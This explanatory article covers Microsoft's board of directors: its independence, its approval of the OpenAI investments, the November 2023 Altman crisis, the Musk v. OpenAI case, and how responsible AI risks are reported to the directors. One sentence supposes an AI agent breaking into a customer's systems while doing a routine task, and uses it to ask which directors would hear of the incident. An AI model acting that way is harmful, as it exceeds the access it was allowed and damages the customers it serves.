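# Microsoft's board of directors and its oversight of AI and OpenAI

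## Who sits on Microsoft's board and how independent it is

Microsoft's shareholders elect its board of directors each year to oversee the company's management. The board approved the investments that made Microsoft the largest backer of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and is responsible for overseeing how Microsoft builds and sells its own AI. The chief executive is the only director who runs any part of Microsoft. Most directors lead or used to lead another large organization.

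A company's board hires the chief executive, judges that person's work and can dismiss them. It approves the largest deals. It also oversees risk, which means asking executives what could go seriously wrong and whether anyone is dealing with it. Management handles the rest, including choosing products, negotiating contracts, hiring engineers and deciding when a model is ready to ship. Microsoft's own outline of how its board works lists evaluating the chief executive, succession planning and risk oversight among the directors' duties. A billion-dollar stake in an outside laboratory is the sort of decision that goes to a board, but the launch of a new chatbot usually isn't, and directors may hear of it only in summary.

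Microsoft (2026) lists Washington as its state of incorporation in its securities filings, so its directors owe their duties under Washington law rather than the law of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated. Directors have much the same core duty in both states, which is to act in good faith, with reasonable care, and in what they honestly believe to be the company's interest. Microsoft says that shareholders elect every director annually, that a director with no rival candidate needs a majority of the votes cast, and that holders of 15% of the shares can call a special meeting.

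### The chair and the lead independent director

Satya Nadella has been chief executive since February 2014 and chair of the board since June 2021, according to Reed (2026), in *Satya Nadella Holds Microsoft Ceo Role With Chairman Since June 2021*. The person whose performance the directors judge therefore also leads them. When Microsoft announced the change in 2021, it said that Nadella would lead the work of setting the board's agenda, because he knew the business well enough to pick out the right opportunities and risks. That is a fair argument for combining the jobs. It is also the main reason to worry about combining them, since directors are unlikely to spend much time on a risk that never reaches the agenda. (A shareholder proposal on the 2026 ballot asks Microsoft to split the two roles.)

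As a check on a chair who is also chief executive, Microsoft has a lead independent director, who leads the other outside directors. Microsoft gave the post to Sandra Peterson, an operating partner at the private equity firm Clayton, Dubilier & Rice, in March 2023 (Microsoft, 2023). According to the 2021 announcement, the lead independent director can give the independent directors' views on board agendas, call meetings of those directors, set the agenda for their private sessions, and lead the evaluation of the chief executive. The private sessions take place without management at every quarterly board meeting, according to Microsoft's *Corporate Governance*. Peterson also talks regularly with the company's large institutional investors.

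The independent directors also choose the chair, and they re-elected Nadella on the same day that Peterson took up the new post. In principle, they could remove him as chair without a shareholder vote. Their independence is weaker when it comes to information. Peterson can convene the independent directors whenever it seems necessary, but much of the material they receive still comes from people who work for Nadella.

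### The 2026 nominees

Microsoft's board is about to shrink. Three of its thirteen directors are not standing in the shareholder vote on December 8, 2026 (Microsoft's *Annual Meeting* page), and the only new nominee is John Collison, co-founder and president of the payments company Stripe. On October 21, Microsoft filed its proxy statement, the document that tells shareholders whom and what they are voting on. The same day, Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board* that Hugh Johnston, finance chief of Disney and chair of the board's Audit Committee, was leaving, as was LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who had announced his exit in June.

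Then in November Emma Walmsley withdrew as well. Microsoft said in a supplementary filing that her decision did not come from any disagreement over operations, policies or practices, according to the Chinese-language news story *微软董事Walmsley放弃2026年连任竞选，董事会规模将缩减至11人* (凤凰网, 2026). That leaves eleven nominees, and Microsoft classes all but Nadella as independent. Their average age is 59, their average tenure is 6.8 years, and four are women.

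The jobs and committee seats below are as of October 2025 and come from Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025). The exceptions are Collison and Carmine Di Sibio, who joined the board in May 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced their committee seats at the time.

| Nominee | Main job | Director since | Committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Collison | President, Stripe | New nominee | None yet |
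| Carmine Di Sibio | Former chief executive, EY | 2026 | Audit; Compensation |
| Teri List | Former finance chief, Gap | 2014 | Audit; Governance and Nominating |
| Catherine MacGregor | Chief executive, Engie | 2023 | Compensation; Public policy |
| Mark Mason | Finance chief, Citigroup | 2023 | Governance and Nominating |
| Satya Nadella | Chief executive, Microsoft | 2014 | None |
| Sandra Peterson | Operating partner, Clayton, Dubilier & Rice | 2015 | Governance and Nominating (chair); Compensation |
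| Penny Pritzker | Chairman, PSP Partners | 2017 | Public policy (chair) |
| John David Rainey | Finance chief, Walmart | 2025 | None yet in October 2025 |
| Charles Scharf | Chief executive, Wells Fargo | 2014 | Compensation; Governance and Nominating |
| John Stanton | Chairman, Trilogy Partnerships | 2014 | Audit; Public policy |

Six of the eleven directors joined in 2017 or earlier, so they were on the board when it approved the first OpenAI investment in 2019. The other five have joined since 2023.

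The board does much of its detailed work in four standing committees, made up only of independent directors. The Audit Committee oversees the accounts and the outside auditor. The Compensation Committee handles executive pay, and the Governance and Nominating Committee looks for new directors. The remit of the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee (the "public policy committee") includes responsible AI, Microsoft's name for its internal rules and reviews meant to keep its AI systems safe, fair and lawful.

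The departures affect some committees more than others. In October 2025 the public policy committee had five members, and two of them, Hoffman and Walmsley, are now leaving. The Audit Committee had four members. Carlos Rodriguez left the board in December 2025 and Johnston, the committee's chair, leaves this December, so only List and Stanton of the four remain on the slate.

Few of the nominees have a technical background. Nadella trained as an engineer and ran Microsoft's cloud business before becoming chief executive. Collison built a software firm. MacGregor trained as an engineer but spent her career in energy, and Stanton spent his in wireless telephone networks. Half of the ten independent nominees come from finance or accounting: three have been finance chiefs, one runs a bank and one ran the accounting firm EY. None of the ten has led an AI laboratory or worked as an AI researcher.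 This isn't unusual for a large company, and directors can question a risk assessment without being able to train a model. But it means that, unlike Hoffman, they rely on executives or outside advisers to tell them what an AI system can do.

### What "independent" means

"Independent" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Microsoft trades on the Nasdaq exchange, whose listing rules bar some people from counting as independent. These include anyone who worked for the company in the past three years. They also include executives, partners and controlling shareholders of a business that, over the same period, exchanged payments with the company of more than $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's gross revenue, whichever is greater. For everyone else, the board judges whether the director has a relationship that "would interfere with the exercise of independent judgment," in the words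 of Microsoft's *Board Committees* page.

Microsoft's directors decide which of them are independent. The rules under which a director automatically counts as not independent concern payments between Microsoft and the director, or a business that the director runs or controls. A seat on the board of a company in which Microsoft is investing doesn't trigger these rules.

Collison will be a current example if shareholders elect him. Stripe helps run Copilot Checkout, a shopping feature that Microsoft added to its AI assistant in January 2026. Americans can use it to order from Etsy stores and other retailers without leaving the conversation (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*). Microsoft classes Collison as independent, and its proxy statement doesn't mention any business between the two companies. That may be proper, since businesses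 using Stripe processed $1.9 trillion in payments in 2025, and Stripe could earn a lot from Microsoft while staying far below the 5% threshold. But shareholders can't learn from the proxy statement how much business the two companies do.

### Reid Hoffman's overlapping roles

Hoffman's independence is much harder to judge. He joined Microsoft's board in 2017, after Microsoft bought LinkedIn for $26.2 billion, and he was also a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock. He donated to OpenAI, invested in its for-profit arm and sat on its nonprofit board, which then controlled the whole organization. He held both board seats in 2019, when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, so he owed loyalty to both sides of that deal and the ones that followed.

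According to GeekWire (2026), Hoffman co-founded the startup Inflection AI in 2022 with Mustafa Suleyman, who had earlier co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind. In March 2023 Hoffman resigned from OpenAI's nonprofit board, citing potential conflicts with Greylock's AI investments and with his role at Inflection. He did not cite his seat on Microsoft's board, although Microsoft was by then OpenAI's largest backer. In March 2024, while Hoffman was still a Microsoft director, Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff, put Suleyman in charge of a new division called Microsoft AI, and struck a licensing deal with Inflection reportedly worth $650 million.

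Seven months after that, Microsoft classed Hoffman as independent. Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2024* (2024) lists every nominee except Nadella as independent, eleven of the twelve.

Hoffman's role at OpenAI did not disqualify him under the automatic part of the Nasdaq independence test, because he was an outside director there and not an executive. A payment of $650 million to Inflection would be far more than 5% of the two-year-old startup's revenue, so an executive or controlling shareholder of Inflection could not have counted as independent. Hoffman was a co-founder, who need not be either. If he was neither, the board had to judge whether the tie compromised him, and it evidently decided that it did not. A skeptical shareholder would want to know how large his stake in Inflection was and what the deal paid him.

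The "independent" label also matters less than which directors voted on which deals. Under Washington's corporation statute, a director can have a conflict of interest when the company makes a deal with another organization on whose board the director sits. The deal can't be challenged on that ground if the directors without a conflict approve it after full disclosure, if shareholders approve it, or if it was fair to the company. Conflicted directors usually disclose the interest and leave the room. GeekWire's account of Hoffman's tenure doesn't mention whether he did so for OpenAI or Inflection. The board may not have voted on Inflection at all. Microsoft earned $101.8 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, and at a company that size, executives may well have had the authority to sign a $650 million license themselves.

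There is a case for having someone like Hoffman on the board. In 2019 OpenAI was a research laboratory with an odd legal structure and almost no revenue, and most of Microsoft's directors had no experience that would help them judge it. Hoffman knew the people and the technology, so he could tell the other directors which of management's claims about OpenAI were plausible and warn them early if something was going wrong.

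His knowledge was most useful in the decisions he should have stayed out of. Taking part meant advising Microsoft on how much to pay an organization whose interests he was also bound to protect, while stepping out meant Microsoft voted without its best-informed director. A conflicted director can instead brief the others and then leave, but they must discount the briefing, and they are the people least able to tell by how much. Stepping out of a vote also doesn't undo what a director has learned about both companies' plans by sitting on both boards.

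Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US antitrust law from 1914, bars anyone from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time. It doesn't apply if the sales on which the two firms compete make up less than 2% of either firm's total sales, which for Microsoft in early 2023 meant roughly $4 billion a year. OpenAI had started selling ChatGPT subscriptions only a month before Hoffman resigned from its nonprofit board. While OpenAI was mostly a laboratory that Microsoft funded, the law probably did little to prevent him from sitting on both boards. It would be more likely to prevent the same arrangement today, because both companies now sell AI assistants to the same customers.

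Hoffman told Microsoft on June 2, 2026 that he would not seek re-election. He told Nadella on his podcast that he wanted to go back to "founder mode" and concentrate on Manas AI, the cancer drug-discovery startup he co-founded. Microsoft said in its filing that he was not leaving over any disagreement with management about operations, policies or practices. US securities rules require a company to report such a disagreement if its executives know of one. The filing does not show whether the overlaps had become a burden to either side.

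Shareholders had not forced Hoffman out either. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative shareholder group, urged a vote against him three years in a row, citing his political activities among other concerns (he is a prominent Democratic donor). He won every time, the last time in December 2025, though he needed only a bare majority of the votes cast under the voting rules that Microsoft (2025) published with that year's results.

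## How the board approved the OpenAI investment, and the 2023 crisis

Most of what outsiders know about the board's decisions on OpenAI comes from the lawsuit Musk v. OpenAI. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated about $38 million to it, sued in August 2024, accusing its leaders of turning a charity into a business. He later added Microsoft as a defendant for allegedly helping them. The case made public thousands of pages of emails, texts and depositions, along with details of two memos that executives sent to Microsoft's board in June 2019 and January 2023. Musk's lawyers picked the exhibits released before the trial to support his claims, as GeekWire pointed out, so events missing from them may still have happened.

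### The first $1 billion

Microsoft's executives were initially hesitant about OpenAI. They gave it discounted computing from 2016, but in 2017 they rejected its request for far more because of the cost. In early 2018 Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs," the chips used to train AI models.

On June 12, 2019, in an email released as Nadella and Scott's *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019), Scott told Nadella and Bill Gates that he had been wrong to dismiss the leading AI labs while they competed at game-playing stunts. Google's lead in language models had changed his mind. Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own copy of Google's BERT-large model, even though it had the design to work from. Google had had the model for at least six months before that, so by Scott's count it had had a year to put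 BERT into products and move on to larger models. Nadella forwarded the email the same day to Amy Hood, the finance chief, as an explanation of "why I want us to do this."

That month Scott and Hood asked the board, in a confidential memo, to approve a $1 billion investment in OpenAI. According to GeekWire, Scott warned that Google had pulled ahead by using its own AI training infrastructure and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" the results. He added in an appendix that "gaps in experience and talent" would make it slow and risky for Microsoft to build a program alone. He also wanted a "frontier AI workload" on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, meaning a customer that would push Azure hard enough to show engineers what they needed to build, an advantage Google already had. These arguments all concern competition, and GeekWire's account mentions nothing in the memo about AI safety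 or OpenAI's charitable mission.

Gates, who was still a Microsoft director (he left the board in March 2020), disagreed with the plan. Nadella testified that Gates was clear in "wanting us to just do our own." No other director's objection has become public, and neither has how Gates voted or whether he made his case to the other directors. Nadella also testified that he and Scott drove the decision because they thought OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than the alternatives.

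Hood's doubts were narrower and concerned the cap that OpenAI's for-profit arm placed on investors' returns, supposedly to protect OpenAI's mission. In July, after the memo had gone to the board, she wrote to Nadella, Scott and others that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and so neither "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic." She wasn't arguing against the deal, and she expected Microsoft to make its real money from Azure if OpenAI succeeded.

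The board approved the investment, and Microsoft announced it in July 2019. Musk's lawyers gave a slightly different account in a filing excerpted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026). They said the board first approved $2 billion, and Microsoft then cut the sum to $1 billion in the hope that a smaller investment would "press OpenAI to commercialize." The two accounts may be consistent, since the final deal included an option for a second billion. If the lawyers are right, someone at Microsoft, perhaps the directors themselves, used the size of the investment to push OpenAI toward selling products.

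Reid Hoffman, who sat on both boards, seems to have helped with the deal. In an October 2022 exchange that Heath also published, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Hoffman "instrumental to getting the first MSFT deal done." Altman didn't say what Hoffman had done, or whether he acted as a director of Microsoft or of OpenAI.

In March 2018, a year before the memo, Scott heard about OpenAI's commercial plans and wrote to Nadella and other executives: "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He added that he couldn't imagine they had funded an open research effort so that it could become a closed business. There is no sign that his question reached the board. Musk's lawyers made the email central to their claim that Microsoft knew OpenAI was abandoning its mission. Scott testified that the donor he had in mind was Hoffman, and that he learned later in 2018 that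 Hoffman was investing in the for-profit arm. He also testified that Microsoft still had a lot of technical, financial, legal and governance checks to do before committing. When Musk's lawyer asked whether those checks had covered nonprofit law, Scott said he didn't know.

### The 2021 and 2023 rounds

In March 2021 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, but it didn't tell the public until January 2023. No memo to the board about this round has come to light, nor has any record of a vote. The directors probably approved it, since a smaller commitment had gone to them in 2019. The evidence on this round concerns executives, who in October 2020 discussed the perception that they were "effectively owning" OpenAI. Musk had tweeted the month before that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft," and Nadella said they needed to think about Musk's point of view.

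The $10 billion round was a far bigger decision, and Microsoft was preparing for it months before ChatGPT came out. In April 2022 Nadella warned colleagues by email that Microsoft could end up like IBM in the 1980s, with OpenAI as the new Microsoft. IBM had hired Microsoft to supply the operating system for its first PC, and Microsoft went on to dominate the industry. On the stand, Nadella called the investment a "one-way door," GeekWire reported. Microsoft couldn't build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so its own AI teams would have less computing power. He said Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI."

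Microsoft executives also attached conditions. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI needed to reach $100 million in revenue for Microsoft to keep investing.

In January 2023, the month Microsoft announced the deal, its president, Brad Smith, sent the board a memo that put the possible return at $92 billion on a cumulative investment of $13 billion. The reports of the testimony don't cover how the directors voted, or what Smith told them about safety or about relying so heavily on one outside laboratory.

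### Where the $92 billion came from

Each round of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI limited how much Microsoft could take out. The limits, which appear in Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), add up to exactly $92 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) treated that figure as a goal, but it looks more like a ceiling.

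| Round | Invested | Most Microsoft could receive | Multiple | Known part of Microsoft's board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 | Scott and Hood's memo; approval |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 | None public |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion at first | 6 | Smith's memo |
| Total | $13 billion | $92 billion | About 7 | |

A footnote in Smith's memo mentioned a 20% annual increase in the cap starting in 2025. If that applied to the whole $92 billion, four increases would bring the cap to about $191 billion. Gonzalez Rogers described the increase as applying to the $60 billion from the 2023 round. If only that part grew, it would reach about $124 billion, and the total would be about $156 billion. A cap that rises by 20% a year isn't much of a limit unless profits arrive quickly, which supports Hood's remark from 2019.

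Nadella confirmed the figures in court but said the return could just as easily have been zero. He has a point, because an investment's maximum return is a poor guide to its expected return. If the outcome had been all or nothing, Microsoft would have needed about a 14% chance of collecting the full $92 billion to break even on its $13 billion, ignoring the years of waiting and any benefit to Azure. Whether the investment was prudent depended on how likely the directors thought success was, and no public record shows what odds anyone gave them.

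Microsoft also had more at stake than the $13 billion. Michael Wetter, a corporate development executive, testified that total spending related to OpenAI, including cloud infrastructure and hosting, would exceed $100 billion by June 2026. He put direct revenue from the partnership at about $9.5 billion through March 2025. Most of the OpenAI-related spending was therefore outside the investments covered in the two memos. It isn't clear whether the directors approved that spending as part of the OpenAI partnership or Microsoft's general spending on data centers.

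### Influence without a board seat

Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's nonprofit board. Its formal power came from the 2019 partnership agreement, under which investors in the for-profit arm had to consent to "Major Decisions." These included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Consent required a majority of the investors, weighted by how much each had put in. Microsoft's first $1 billion made up 85% of the total, so no majority was possible without Microsoft. Wetter testified that Microsoft's share reached 98% at one point.

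Musk's lawyers argued that these approval rights amounted to control. They also confronted Nadella with his remark about OpenAI to the podcaster Kara Swisher, "we are below them, above them and around them." Nadella answered that he had meant technology, and that Microsoft could have carried on if OpenAI had collapsed. Wetter testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" and had never rejected an approval request.

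That spotless record is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI's leaders knew which decisions needed Microsoft's consent and had good reason to settle terms before asking for it. A veto can shape a deal even if it is never used. Microsoft could block a merger, but that power didn't let it run the company. It couldn't choose OpenAI's chief executive or require the nonprofit board to warn it before dismissing him.

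### November 17 to 21, 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Murati, the chief technology officer and the board's choice as interim chief executive, called Nadella and Scott only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman got the news. Scott wrote to colleagues that she sounded as if she "had been run over by a truck." Nobody had consulted Microsoft. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* quotes Nadella's testimony that he was "pretty surprised, to say the least." He thought an OpenAI board member should have contacted him first, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor.

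Nadella wanted to stop OpenAI's staff from leaving for a competitor. By Saturday evening Microsoft had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (short for Responsible Artificial Intelligence), to file when the state office opened on Monday. Smith wrote that Microsoft could then fund the subsidiary and support Altman "in whatever way is needed." By Sunday OpenAI's nonprofit board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch, instead of bringing Altman back. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team.

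Hiring everyone would have cost roughly $25 billion, mostly to make up for the OpenAI shares that employees stood to lose. The total would have risen to $29 billion if Microsoft also paid for the vested shares of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Heath reported that Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, texted both figures to Altman and Nadella. Even the lower figure was almost double what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI since 2019, and close to what it had paid for LinkedIn.

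By Tuesday Altman was negotiating his return and asking Nadella, Scott and Smith about candidates for a new nonprofit board. Scott rejected Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business, with a "strong strong no," according to the unredacted texts published by GeekWire. He suggested Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, but dropped the idea after Nadella pointed out the Amazon connection. Nadella testified that he objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He proposed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in March 2024.

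Altman settled on Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, and asked the Microsoft executives, "can you guys live with it?" Smith had called Summers "too risky," but Summers still got a seat, which lends some support to Nadella's testimony that Altman had started the discussion and that OpenAI's nonprofit board could have ignored Nadella's suggestions. But Altman was asking an investor whose money and computing OpenAI badly needed, and neither of the people Nadella objected to got a seat. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella suggested had a background in AI safety, Nadella said he didn't think safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough "to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up."

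Nadella, Scott and Smith did all of this as executives, and only Nadella sat on Microsoft's board. The published texts and the reported testimony don't mention a meeting of Microsoft's directors that weekend, a call to Sandra Peterson, the lead independent director, or a request for approval. Nadella may well have phoned some directors without the call becoming public, since companies rarely publish board minutes and Musk's lawyers had little reason to look for one. Executives could probably register an empty subsidiary and give opinions on candidates without a board vote, but spending $25 billion would almost certainly have needed one. Nadella announced the offer to hire Altman's team before anyone had put money into the subsidiary, and there is no evidence of whether the directors had agreed to pay. OpenAI announced Altman's return late on Tuesday, so Microsoft never had to carry out the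 offer.

### The observer seat

A few weeks later, Microsoft took a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's nonprofit board, according to Fortune (2024). An observer can usually attend meetings and read the board's papers, so the seat offered some protection against another surprise. Microsoft gave it to Deannah Templeton, one of its executives, rather than a member of its own board. By then, regulators worried that investments like Microsoft's would concentrate access to the best AI models among companies that already dominated other markets. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, after antitrust authorities began examining the arrangement.

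### The 2025 and 2026 agreements

Microsoft's approval rights mattered most in 2025. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. It needed Microsoft's consent, and a financing led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on completing the change by the end of the year.

The two companies first had to agree on what OpenAI was worth, since Microsoft's claim on its profits would convert into a larger share if the valuation was lower. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, estimated $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, estimated $353 billion. A preliminary agreement in September gave Microsoft 32.5%, and new investment diluted this to about 27% by the time the deal closed on October 28, 2025. The deal removed the caps on Microsoft's returns. OpenAI also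 committed to buying $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft lost its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud business.

The deal valued OpenAI at $500 billion, which made Microsoft's 27% stake worth $135 billion. That was about ten times what Microsoft had invested and well above the $92 billion in Smith's memo. Quartz put OpenAI's valuation at more than $850 billion by the time of the trial in May 2026, which would make the same stake worth about $230 billion.

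The companies loosened their ties again as the trial began. Under the 2026 amendment, OpenAI can offer its products on any cloud platform, and Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The companies also dropped a clause that could have cut Microsoft off from future models if OpenAI declared that it had achieved artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work. The role Microsoft's directors played in the 2025 and 2026 agreements isn't public. The trial revealed little about the 2025 deal because Gonzalez Rogers barred most questions to Nadella about the restructuring, which took place after Musk sued.

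### The verdict in Musk v. OpenAI

Musk asked for up to $134 billion from all the defendants. In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers let his main claim against Microsoft go to trial, ruling that Scott's 2018 email, the "effectively owning" notes and other evidence could persuade a jury that Microsoft knew of a breach. Microsoft's lawyers told The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) that they had kept to a few simple themes: that Microsoft had known of no conditions on Musk's donations, that it had been a responsible partner, and that Musk had sued too late. They supported the last argument with Musk's 2020 tweet about Microsoft capturing OpenAI.

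On May 18, 2026, the jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had waited too long to sue. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims as untimely (Fortune, 2026). According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jurors never had to decide whether Microsoft had aided and abetted a breach of charitable trust. Microsoft won on timeliness, so the court did not settle whether its executives had known of any wrongdoing when they asked the board for money.

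Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. By May 22, he had asked for permission to appeal before the court dealt with the rest of the case, including his antitrust claims, and OpenAI had opposed the request.

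## How responsible AI work is reported to the board

Responsible AI work at Microsoft passes through several layers of employees before it reaches the board. Product teams assess their own systems, a central office reviews the riskiest ones, and a council of executives sets policy. Management then briefs the board's public policy committee, which reports to the full board. Microsoft has published a good deal about the work below board level, but much less about what management tells the directors.

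### From product teams to executives

Responsible AI work starts with the team building the product. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard*, a set of internal rules whose second version came out in June 2022, requires the team to write an impact assessment covering who the system could harm and how, then test for those harms and reduce them. For an ordinary feature, the product's managers largely decide whether to ship.

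Teams have to send "sensitive uses" to the Office of Responsible AI. These are systems that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The office also writes the company's AI rules, while the Aether Committee, a group of senior leaders and researchers, gives advice, according to ConductAtlas' *Aether Committee and Office of Responsible AI Governance*.

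In its first *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), Microsoft counted more than 900 sensitive-use submissions since 2019, about 300 of them in 2023. The public policy committee met four times in the 2025 fiscal year. At the 2023 rate, about 75 cases would come in between meetings, so the directors probably see a summary and perhaps a few examples that management picked.

The Responsible AI Council is above the office. Microsoft described it in 2024 as a regular meeting of business, research, policy and engineering leaders, run jointly by Brad Smith and Kevin Scott. It deals with policy and with hard questions that affect more than one product. Microsoft says on its corporate responsibility page that the leaders of its commitments in this area report to Smith, who reports to Nadella.

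Smith and Scott are senior enough to make product teams listen. Both also wrote to the board about investing in OpenAI, Scott in 2019 and Smith in 2023. Directors who depend on this reporting line therefore learn about the opportunity and the danger from the same people, though that doesn't make Smith and Scott bad judges of safety.

Executives also decide how quickly to offer other companies' models on Azure. In early 2025, Nadella sped up the testing and launch of R1, a model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, according to *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025). Microsoft was more careful that August with Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Red-team testers, who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, had reported "ugly" safety findings, so Microsoft offered the model only to selected customers in a private preview. The account mentions no director other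 than Nadella in either decision, which is normal for decisions about a single model.

Employees can also raise concerns about how Microsoft builds or uses its technology through a portal called Trusted Technology Review, which the company described to shareholders in *Additional Information Regarding 2025 Annual Shareholders Meeting* (2025). The portal lets an engineer go around a product manager, but it helps the board only if someone tells the directors what employees have reported.

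### Which directors oversee which AI risks

Under its charter, as quoted on Microsoft's website, the public policy committee is responsible for helping the board oversee "policies and programs and related risks" in several areas, including responsible AI. It also reviews the company's performance in these areas with management. The quoted duty is oversight, which is weaker than the power to approve a model or stop a release.

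Other parts of the board oversee other AI risks. The division below comes from Microsoft's October 2025 proxy statement, and the meeting counts are for the fiscal year that ended in June 2025.

| Risk | Who oversees it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy, including partnerships and investments | Full board | No set frequency; the board met six times, plus strategy sessions |
| Responsible AI policy and AI regulation | Public policy committee | "Regular updates"; four meetings |
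| Harm to users from content or conduct on Microsoft's services | Public policy committee | "Regular updates" |
| Cybersecurity | Full board | At least quarterly |
| Reliability of products and services | Full board | "Regular updates" |
| Data center supply and capacity | Audit and public policy committees | "Regularly" |
| Accounts, investment portfolio and the company-wide risk process | Audit Committee | Internal audit findings quarterly, company-wide risk assessment twice a year; eight meetings |

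There is a minimum number of reviews a year for cybersecurity but not for responsible AI. Directors also see the results of simulated security breaches and discuss recent incidents at other companies. Microsoft describes nothing similar for AI, such as a drill in which a model does something dangerous after release.

The public policy committee has four meetings to cover responsible AI and nine other subjects that Microsoft lists under its programs, including climate change, antitrust and accessibility. It also reviews lobbying and political spending. The committee is about to lose Hoffman, the member who knew most about AI.

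The division also leaves some doubt about who would hear of a serious AI incident. If an AI agent broke into a customer's systems while carrying out a routine task, that could be a cybersecurity matter or a product failure, both of which go to the full board, or a responsible AI matter, which goes to the public policy committee. Committees report back to the board regularly, so all directors should hear of it eventually. But Microsoft's description of the system includes no threshold or deadline for management to tell directors about an AI incident.

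Directors can also seek information without waiting for management. Each committee can hire its own lawyers and advisers. Peterson, as lead independent director, has final authority over the board's agenda and can authorize consultants who report directly to the board. The directors could therefore pay an outside laboratory to test a Microsoft model and bring them the results, though there is no public sign that they have.

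The board's language about AI became more commercial between 2024 and 2025. In their 2024 letter to shareholders, the directors listed values that should guide AI, including fairness, transparency and safety, and pointed to the first transparency report. A year later they were "particularly encouraged" by Microsoft's leadership in AI and called it central to long-term strategy. They mentioned responsible AI near the end, in a list of topics with progress reports for shareholders to read. Little can be inferred from this change, because a letter to shareholders is partly advertising and the same 2025 document contains the fairly specific division of duties in the table.

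### Executive pay

Microsoft's published summary of its 2025 executive pay plan doesn't include an AI safety measure. Financial goals determine 70% of Nadella's cash bonus. The other 30% depends on how the directors judge operational performance in three categories, where they could consider AI safety.

Even then, it wouldn't change Nadella's pay much. At least 70% of each top executive's target pay is in stock, so salary and bonus together make up at most 30%. The part of the bonus that depends on operational performance can therefore be at most 9% of his target pay, and AI safety would be only one of the factors that determine that part.

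After serious security failures, Smith told a House committee in June 2024 that a third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' bonuses would depend on their cybersecurity work. The directors could tie pay to AI safety in the same way. For now, the Compensation Committee mainly praises growth. Its 2025 letter, quoted by Windows Central, credits Nadella and his team with making Microsoft "a clear artificial intelligence leader" and so enabling it to drive long-term growth "through innovation, security, and quality." The achievements reported alongside the letter include 100 million monthly users for the Copilot apps.

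### What Microsoft publishes

Microsoft promised the White House in 2023 that it would report on its responsible AI work every year, and it published its first transparency report in May 2024. The 2024 and 2025 reports explain how teams identify, measure and manage risks, how Microsoft tests models, and what tools it gives customers. They describe the board's role as general oversight and don't record any decision by directors to approve, delay or cancel a release.

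The *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025 is more specific because it covers Microsoft's most capable models. Staff assess whether a model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, or do complex work on its own, such as AI research. They rate the risk as low, medium, high or critical. They must add safeguards that reduce any high or critical risk to medium or low before Microsoft can release the model.

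The final decision to release a model belongs to the executives responsible for AI governance "or their delegates." They receive the test results and a written argument that the benefits of release outweigh the remaining risk. The framework is subject to internal audit and, in general terms, to board oversight. It doesn't reserve any release decision for the directors, even when staff first rated the model a critical risk, and it doesn't require anyone to tell them about a serious incident.

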